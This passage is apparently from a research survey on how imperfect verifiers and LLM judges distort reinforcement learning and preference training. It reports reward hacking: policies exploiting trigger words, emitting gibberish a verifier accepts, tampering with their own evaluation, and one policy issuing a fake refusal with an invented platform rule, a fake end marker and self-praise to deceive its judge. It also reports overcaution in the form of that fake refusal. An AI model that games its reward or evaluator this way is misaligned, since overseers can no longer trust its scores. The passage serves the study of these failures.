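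Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The policy reached 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined while the scores the verifier gave it kept rising. Each result comes from one run, but a verifier that made only random errors with a positive *J* should not have caused such a decline.

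### When one word earns the reward

Egashira and colleagues studied consistent errors on a task where they could always compute the correct answer. The policy had to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with an algorithm closely related to GRPO, using new questions at every step. The models began at about 21% and 16% accuracy, respectively.

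| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
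| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo had lost a lot of accuracy by the end of the run. Consistent false negatives did little damage because the policy stopped using the format that the verifier rejected. Consistent false positives either halted progress early or destroyed the policy's ability.

The "python" result contradicts the prediction based on *J*. That verifier accepted every correct answer, so its true-positive rate was 100% and *J* could never fall below zero. The theory assumes that all wrong attempts have the same chance of acceptance, but here a wrong attempt passed only if it contained the word "python". At the start, about a fifth of ordinary attempts were correct, so their average reward was about 0.2, while an attempt containing "python" always earned 1. The policy therefore learned to write Python-like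 code and make up the code's output.

The policy put the word "Certainly" in front of working that was mostly correct. Once nearly every attempt contained the word, all the rewards were equal, so training could no longer correct the remaining mistakes.

The researchers predicted which words would be harmful by measuring the average true advantage of the attempts that contained them, which they call the conditional advantage. It is positive if those attempts are correct more often than others. They trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. For example, rewarding "reason step by" taught the model to repeat the prompt endlessly instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage, such as "to the result", led to a plateau. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little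 harm, because training on correct answers made them disappear before the policy could exploit them.

A low error rate at the start did not guarantee safety. In one test, the verifier accepted wrong answers only if they were slightly too high, or only if they were slightly too low. Although this error was smaller than accepting both, it did more damage, apparently because it pushed the policy's estimates in one direction.

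Making the errors less consistent helped. When the word "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies no longer exploited the word, and training was close to normal.

### The verifier that rejected English

In the most extreme test of false negatives, the verifier rejected any answer that a language-detection program identified as English. At first it rejected nearly every correct answer, so *J* was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, the verifier began to accept its correct answers, and accuracy then improved. OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words until the program no longer identified them as English.

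Both policies learned arithmetic, but they also learned an unintended habit. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a slow but successful run. The workaround could also interact with other errors. When Egashira and colleagues combined the English rule with a false reward for "Certainly", Qwen's switch to Chinese kept it from using the word and its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

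They also tried using the accurate verifier for some of the steps. Using it for one step in ten repaired most of the damage in the runs that had plateaued, but the runs that had collapsed required it for every second step. The policies usually kept the rewarded word or habit and learned to combine it with correct working, so the faulty verifier still accepted everything.

### What the optimistic results assume

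Real verifiers make consistent errors, but a policy does not always exploit them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter code model on the same 250 problems. One copy's programs had to pass the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's had to pass about a hundred newer ones. The weak tests accepted the same wrong programs every time and inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new problems the two copies scored only 0.2 points apart. The share of false positives hardly changed during training. These false positives came from many different bugs, so the policy apparently had no single trick to learn. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and 400 steps.

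Mathematical verifiers had larger effects in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks when trained with a rule-based checker that rejected correct answers in unfamiliar forms. Having a small language model recheck the rejected answers raised the average to 57.3%, and longer training did not close the gap. The false negatives therefore lowered the accuracy that the policy reached, perhaps because it had no information about which form the answer key used.

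Huang and colleagues then trained the small model to be a better verifier. It became more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 training steps the policy learned to produce single brackets or long stretches of gibberish that the verifier accepted as correct. The reward rose sharply while the true success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply.

The optimistic results assume that a verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the attempt is correct. The policy can then earn more reward only by being right more often. According to *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), four analyses of noisy rewards, including the one based on *J*, also treat each error as an independent draw. In the pessimistic results, wording, format or some other feature of the attempt also affects the verdict, so the policy can raise its reward without improving. The harm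 depends on how often the policy already produces that feature and whether the feature correlates with correctness. A *J* measured before training cannot establish either, because it describes only the policy's initial attempts.

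## Models trained on their own verdicts and the wrong answers they learn to defend

Many tasks have no answer key or test suite, so developers let a language model judge the policy's answers, and the most readily available judge is the policy itself. A model that misunderstands a problem may then approve its own mistake and train on it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how severe this problem can become. (This study is separate from the code experiments of Zhou and colleagues.) It used school mathematics problems, which have an answer key, but kept the key out of training.

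### Self-judging with a hidden answer key

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on word problems from GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model answered 128 questions four times each. It then judged its own answers. For each one, it read the question, the answer and a short explanation, and scored the answer's correctness from 0 to 1. It accepted answers that scored at least 0.5. If a question had both accepted and rejected answers, the pipeline trained the model on a pair that preferred an accepted answer to a rejected one.

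The hidden anchor is an answer key used only for auditing. A program compared the model's final answers to 1,319 other questions with the key. The judge had no access to the key, and the key did not affect which answers became winners or losers.

Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate held at about 0.9 and accuracy stayed flat.

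Training also changed the judge, which might have become more lenient. Zhou tested this by using the original model as the judge throughout. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training and 89% of those the policy gave afterwards, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average after training than before. They were neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

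A control experiment used the answer key instead of the judge to pick winners and losers. The gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation. Accuracy rose by only 3 points in the control, which suggests that two short rounds could not have taught the model much arithmetic under any reward. The flat accuracy under self-judging is therefore weaker evidence against it than the rising pass rate.

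### How large the gap can get

Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *e* the judge's false-positive rate and *f* its false-negative rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − *f* of the correct answers and a share *e* of the wrong ones:

pass rate = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Subtracting the accuracy *a* gives the amount by which the judge overstates it:

gap = (1 − *a*)*e* − *af*

Before training, *a* was 0.209, *e* was 0.651 and *f* was about 0.036, which gives a gap of 0.51. So more than two thirds of the final gap of 0.74 existed before the policy learned anything from the judge.

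The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer (*e* = 1 and *f* = 0). It then equals 1 − *a*, the share of wrong answers. The gap can reach 0.80 for a policy with 20% accuracy, but only 0.10 for one with 90% accuracy. The table compares this limit with the gaps Zhou measured after training, except in the last row, where training caused no inflation.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
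|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, variants of the school problems, normal reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

Zhou's main result comes from a deliberately weakened model. Zhou switched off its reasoning mode and asked for only a final answer and a brief trace, so that it would fail often on a task with a reliable answer key. When the models reasoned normally, they got 76% to 88% of the school problems right, and the gap was only 0.086 to 0.125. A negative gap means the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

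The gap can be small even when the judge is bad at detecting errors. With normal reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because few answers were wrong. On harder tasks, a policy can have low accuracy without any artificial handicap. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, solved about 30% of a set of recent programming problems. As its own judge, it accepted 45% of its wrong programs, which produced a gap of 0.28 before any training.

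The effect also varied between models and between runs. Llama-3.1-8B initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and self-training inflated its pass rate less. Gemma-3-12B showed clear inflation in three of five runs and none in the other two, although all five began from the same model.

### When self-judging works at first

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, got much better results on the same set of school problems, at least for a while. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a version without instruction training, and let it write out its solutions. The reward was the log-probability that the current model would say yes when shown a solution and asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as quickly as with an answer key.

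When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, or included the claim that it was the only logical conclusion.

The two studies differ in their models, algorithms and length of training, so the reason for the early success is uncertain. One likely factor is that this policy could reason its way to correct solutions, which a fairly accurate judge could then reinforce. Zhou's policy had little room to reason and seldom produced a correct answer.

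The collapse also shows a weakness in using the gap formula as a forecast. At 90% accuracy the gap cannot exceed 0.10, but that limit applies only while accuracy stays at 90%. If training rewards empty assertions, accuracy falls and the possible gap grows. Zhou treats the starting accuracy as a practical limit because self-training barely changed accuracy in those experiments.

Giving the judge some true answers largely prevented the collapse. When Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in 10% of the judge's prompts, accuracy stayed stable over the longer run. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

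### Wrong answers that convince other judges

A developer might expect a different model to catch what the policy's own judge misses. Zhou gave the answers of the 4-billion-parameter policy to several judges that had taken no part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
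| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

The policy was trained only on its own verdicts, but every other judge also accepted more of its wrong answers. Requiring all three model families to agree barely helped, since the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers and Llama alone accepted 57%. The 55% comes from the run with the mildest effect, and the panel's average across the three runs was 65%.

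If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have let through 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards, the product of their individual rates. It actually let through 44% and 55%, and shared errors explain the difference. After training, though, individual error rates were so high that even independent judges would have let through nearly half of the wrong answers.

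An example shows why such a panel cannot correct its own errors. Suppose half of the policy's wrong answers look plausible and half look clumsy. Each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the clumsy ones, so each accepts half of the wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept 12.5% of the wrong answers. But they all tend to accept the plausible ones, so the actual share is 36.5% (half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³). If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the share rises to about 73%.

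Zhou proves a general version of this for a panel of judges under any voting rule in which an extra vote in favour can never turn acceptance into rejection. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the panel's error rate. To avoid this, at least one judge has to check something other than plausibility, for instance by running a program or solving the problem itself.

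When the panel was used as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts also averaged the scores of four models, which made the reward smoother, but accuracy still eventually collapsed.

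### How many independent votes a panel holds

Judges share many errors even on answers that no policy has trained to fool them. A standard formula converts a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0, every judge counts in full, and if ρ is 1, the whole panel counts as one judge.

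In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the counted errors may be defensible readings.

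Better ways of combining the panel's votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. Giving the better judges more weight doesn't help when no judge objects to a wrong answer.

Stronger models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs with trusted labels. The models' average accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

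Weaker judges added some independence. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, the effective number of independent judges was 3.8. But the panel's majority verdict was less accurate than that of the three frontier models, at 91.5% against 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The effective number of judges measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, but it does not predict which panel will be right most often.

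Some pipelines keep a preference pair only if most judges agree on the winner. This filter removes many isolated errors but keeps the pairs that the whole panel misjudges.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou's judge could solve most of the problems on which it accepted wrong answers. Its ordinary instructions already told it to solve each problem independently. When a stronger prompt told it to work out the answer before scoring and to reject the candidate if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-question sample.

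Zhou then required the judge, which could still see the candidate, to write down its own final answer before comparing the two. The pipeline accepted the candidate only if the answers matched. This cut the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012, or roughly one accepted wrong answer in the sample. A Llama judge's rate fell similarly, to 0.035. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, calls this procedure commit-first judging.

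If a judge solves a problem independently of the candidate answer, it accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The judge's earlier false-positive rate of 71.9% was about ten times that limit, so its supposedly independent solutions must have been influenced by the candidate answers it was shown.

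Zhou also tested a stricter version, in which the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate. This version provided the training reward in three runs and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audits. The change prevented the inflation, but the policy's mathematical accuracy stayed about the same.

The experiments with Gemma favoured the remedy, a judge that solves the problems itself. This judge used its reasoning mode and could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write at most 256, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. The policy's reasoning was also suppressed, which made the judge a much stronger solver than the model it assessed. A judge has no such advantage on problems at the limit of the model's ability.

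In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied judges that use their own answers as references. Across 11 models and 21 tasks, they found only a weak correlation between how well a model solved a task and how well it judged other answers, mainly because the judges were sensitive to the answers they were shown. Using the judges' own answers as references made the correlation much stronger. This helps a judge that can solve the task, but it also makes a poor solver's verdicts depend on its own mistakes.

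### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Code experiments by Zhou show that committing to a solution before judging can make a weak solver a worse judge. Without any training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge selected among them. When Qwen3-8B was the judge, committing to its own solution first reduced the gap between its verdicts and the hidden tests from 0.38 to 0.23. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, committing first raised the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong.

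Gozel found the same problem with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs in 12 rounds of eight, and the best two from each round served as the starting point for the next. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which acted as the judge through a widely used evaluation package. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were really correct. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests:

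| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Commit-first judge, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the winning program merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch, into 1–4. The ordinary judge described what the faulty line did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. The commit-first judge had a correct solution of its own and rejected the error.

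In the second task, the judge committed to a solution that wrongly accepted malformed durations. One run ended with programs that passed 0.667 of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's solution, although their average score was 0.99. The other run recovered to 0.958.

A developer can test for this with little effort by asking the judge to solve the tasks and checking its answers against hidden tests. In three attempts at each task, Opus 4.8 solved the interval problem once and never solved the duration problem. The single success suggests that the perfect result in the first row was partly luck, since the judge commits to one solution for the whole run. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the interval problem all three times, and as an ordinary judge it was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs.

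The experiment is small. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses evaluators, ran few repetitions, and two other tasks were too easy to reveal anything. Still, the problem is widespread. Among 24 default judge configurations in eight popular software packages, none used commit-first judging. Nine prompted the judge to reason step by step with the candidate already in view, much like the prompt that failed in Zhou's tests.

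### Tasks with many good answers

Commit-first judging requires a program to check whether two answers match. This is simple for numbers but makes little sense for essays, because two good essays on the same subject may share hardly a sentence. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

Experiments on reference answers suggest that an essay written by the judge would be a poor substitute. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what judges saw when they looked for errors. A reference answer helped on questions with one right answer. But on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary from a dataset to the original article removed 82% of the gain in precision from the article. A judge's own attempt would also introduce the judge's mistakes.

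Open-ended tasks therefore still depend on judges that assess the text itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether such a judge is safer as a reward if it reasons before giving a score. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict those scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, having learned to do so from the large model's reasoning. The researchers then used the small judges to train policies.

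When the judges did not reason, the policies' scores from their own judge rose to nearly 9, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later.

Policies trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also received high scores from gpt-oss-120b. When prompted for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, one policy generated a refusal stating that platform rules prohibited writing essays. The output also included a fake end-of-response marker, text praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule banning this particular request. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from this policy, and all of them used the same strategy.

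The large judge accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal a 9. Its instructions already warned against manipulation, and adding rules against this specific trick did not help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing pairs of answers. The policy built on the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies built on two other models scored lower on this benchmark.

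Liu and colleagues found that the policies' high scores from gpt-oss-120b depended on whether the small judges had learned from its reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges only to match its scores, the policies fooled the small judges but not the large one. The small judges plausibly picked up the large model's blind spots by imitating its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit a small judge could exploit the large one too.

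The smaller judges' agreement with the large judge on ordinary answers did not predict this difference. On a measure of agreement, a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with a list of criteria for each task scored 89.7, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. When the two were used as training rewards, the large judge's scores moved in opposite directions. The reasoning judge would have looked like a success without the inspection by hand.

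### Training the verifier

Several groups try to improve the verifier instead of only changing its procedure. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, observe that a model can often find the flaw in a solution when it sees a correct one beside it. They use one copy of the model, which sees the reference solution, as a teacher. A second copy, which sees only the attempted solution, learns to produce the same verdict and criticism, so the trained verifier doesn't need the reference.

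In the test, Qwen3-8B revised its solutions for up to 20 rounds in response to the verifier's criticism. With an untrained verifier, the scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained one were three to five times as likely to be correct. On mathematics problems that the model had originally solved less than a fifth of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. Training the verifier only to give the right verdict helped much less.

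Wu and Raghunathan also trained the policy to use the criticism, which raised its first-attempt accuracy on those problems from 36.7% to 47.7%. This policy had already gone through reinforcement learning, which explains its higher starting point. The reward came from an answer key, so the policy could not earn reward by persuading the verifier that a wrong answer was right. Most of the first-attempt improvement did not require the trained verifier. Across both difficulty groups, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% with the model's own untrained criticism and to 31.2% with the trained verifier's.

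Other projects keep training the verifier while the policy changes. *V1* (2026) trains a model to write programs and to compare them, using tests to check both the programs and the verdicts. If the verifier is rewarded for recognising that two programs are both bad, the model can learn to write empty programs, which are easy to judge. *V1* prevents this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

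*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge alongside the policy using reference answers. In a biomedical test, a fixed Claude Haiku judge gave rising rewards while the policy's outputs collapsed into a narrow template that did not belong to the field. The outputs did not collapse with a Qwen3-14B judge that continued to learn. The judges were different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of continued training.

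*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a checkable reward with a second model that learns to distinguish the policy's outputs from human demonstrations. The researchers tested it on number puzzles in which the policy could tamper with its own evaluation. The policy began to cheat around training step 30, but the cheating soon fell almost to zero. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the second model learned to recognise it as a sign of machine output and gave it a lower reward. They do not claim that this will always happen. The method depends on demonstrations that mostly show the desired behaviour, though 10% of those in this test contained cheating.

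## Synthetic preference data and the tastes of the judge that labels it

When a judge compares two emails or two explanations, both may be acceptable, and the verdict only ranks them. Developers collect many such verdicts as synthetic preference data, using models both to write the answers and to pick the better ones. On these tasks, the judge typically errs by favouring features such as length, headings or a certain tone, rather than by accepting wrong answers as in the self-judged school mathematics. A slight preference in the judge can become a strong habit in the model being trained, because each newly trained model writes the answers for the next round.

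### From ranked answers to the next policy

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 70B both to write answers and to judge them. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. In each round, the model then wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became the winner and loser of a preference pair. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second produced 6,942.

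Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on these pairs without a separate reward model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, give the loss, which for a single pair is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*) / π₀(*l*)) ] )

Here π(*w*) and π(*l*) are the probabilities that the policy in training gives to the winner and the loser, and π₀ is a copy of the policy frozen before the round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the winner's probability, relative to the frozen copy, by more than it raises the loser's. The constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy near the copy. With a small β, the policy has to move further to lower the loss by the same amount.

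At the start of a round the policy and the copy are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the winner twice as likely and the loser half as likely, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With the β of 0.1 that Yuan and colleagues used, σ rises only to 0.535 and the loss falls only to 0.626, so training keeps raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

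The loss does not encode why the judge preferred one response to the other. If the preferred responses tend to be both more accurate and longer, the policy can lower the loss by making its responses more accurate, longer or both.

The new policy then generates the next batch of answers and, in the self-rewarding version, scores them too. After a round of DPO, Chen and colleagues score each answer by β · log(π / π₀) instead of using a prompted judge. This score, which they call the implicit reward, is high if the training made that answer more likely. They use it to pick the preferred and rejected answers for the next round.

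### How a weak preference for length grows

Even a weak correlation between a judge's scores and answer length can make the preferred answers noticeably longer than the rejected ones. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, and the lengths of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 400 characters. If scores and lengths both follow a bell curve, the winner of a comparison between two answers is on average 135 characters longer than the loser. If the pipeline pairs the best of four answers with the worst, the average gap is 247 characters, and with sixteen answers it is 424. Sampling more candidates makes the difference in quality clearer, but it widens the difference in length by the same factor.

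In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the average answer grew from 1,092 (presumably characters) before the first round of preference training to 1,552 after it and 2,552 after the second. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The scoring instructions discouraged padding only in the criterion for the fifth point, while the criterion for the fourth rewarded comprehensive answers.

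Some of the improvement was probably real. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers chose later models over a baseline more often than they chose earlier ones, and the model's rankings of answers agreed slightly better with human rankings after each round. But length can sway people too, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed to the results.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much answer length can contribute to a model's win rate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, using labels from a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings. They report both a raw win rate against GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a length-controlled rate, which corrects for differences in answer length.

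| Model | Average answer length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1, no penalty | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 2, with length penalty | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3, with length penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Round 3, never penalised | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

Without a length penalty, answers grew to four times their original length, and the raw win rate was 12 points higher than the length-controlled one. One of the long answers, a numbered list of reasons the moon is visible by day, includes the false claim that a full moon is almost as bright as the sun.

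The penalty adds α times the winner's extra length, in tokens, to the quantity inside σ. With the α of 0.02 that Liu, Zhou and colleagues used, a winner that is 100 tokens longer starts with a bonus of 2. This lowers the loss as if the policy had already mostly learned the pair, so the push towards that winner is only about a quarter as strong as it would be without the penalty. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the push is nearly twice as strong. The shorter winner therefore counts about seven times as much as the longer one, and the policy learns mainly from pairs whose better answer is not the longer one.

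The penalty controlled length, but accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K still fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model scored 20.7% after three rounds with the penalty, 18.1% after three without it and 22.1% after a single round of ordinary DPO.

Chen and colleagues corrected for length in the labels instead of in the loss. The dataset behind the original preference training was almost balanced in length, but in the next round the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They subtracted a small amount per character from each answer's score and adjusted that amount until the preferred answers were on average 21 characters shorter.

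A third place to intervene is the choice of preference pairs. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), where the model also judges its own verdicts, removing the length control from this step raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled win rate. A developer who tracked only the raw win rate would therefore have removed the control.

### Length and style since 2025

Newer judges do not all share the preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five by padding answers without improving them. Three, including Llama, favoured the padded versions; GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five generally chose the longer one, as they should.

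*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that scored answers one at a time. Some judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly scored padded answers slightly lower than clean ones. GPT-4o's average fell from 9.12 to 8.78 out of 10. However, the researchers had selected clean answers with near-perfect scores, so padding could not have raised the scores much. Pairwise comparisons, which DPO needs, may also reveal preferences that don't show up in single scores.

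Some pairwise judges still favour longer answers more than people do. In the multilingual benchmark *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B favoured them about 10 points more than people did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less. A pair that people call a tie should not train the policy to prefer either answer, but when the judge picked a winner in such a pair, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

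Other features of style can have a larger effect than length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared answers that differed in one feature. Reward models and judges preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose version 60.1%. On average, the features it studied, which also included jargon and vagueness, correlated positively with the trained models' preferences (+0.36) and slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12).

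Preference training can produce short answers as well as long ones. In an experiment on teaching a model new facts, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used winning answers that followed a short template. Ordinary DPO moved the policy's answers towards that template, at about 15 words. The debiased method moved them towards the long, free-form losing answers, and the policy's answers reached 382 words by the end of training. Many of the extra words were useful, because the policy recalled the relevant passage before answering, and that passage typically contained the answer.

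A loop can also favour brevity. In the theoretical model of *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the policy already gives it. Each additional token can only lower that probability, so this reward favours short and typical answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applied the loop to individual steps of mathematical solutions. From round to round, the solutions had fewer but longer steps.

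Correcting a reward model's bias toward one feature can shift the problem to another feature. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models rely on several features that overlap with quality, and when a policy can no longer gain reward from one, it exploits the others. The paper cites a study in which two methods of removing length bias lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* proposes a more targeted fix, adding preference pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is rejected. Developers can add such pairs only for features that someone has identified.

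### Preference leakage

Length is easy to measure, but a judge can also favour a combination of phrasing, layout and emphasis that has no name. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the judge that evaluates a model is related to the model that wrote its training data. They distinguish three relations:

- The data generator and the judge are the same model.
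- One inherits from the other, either because developers fine-tuned it from the other or because it learned from the other's outputs.
- The two belong to one family, such as different versions of GPT, and share a design and much of their original training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training so that the students had not already learned another model's style. The three large models then judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

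The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same contest. On AlpacaEval, the Mistral student of GPT-4o played the Mistral student of Gemini. GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1% of the wins and Gemini gave that student 36.8%, so GPT-4o's figure exceeds their average of 45.95% by 9.15 points, or 19.9% of that average. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure exceeds their average of 54.05% by 9.15 points, or 16.9% of that average. The leakage score is the mean of the two percentages, 18.4%. If one student were better and both judges were fair, they would favour it equally and the score would be zero.

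| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

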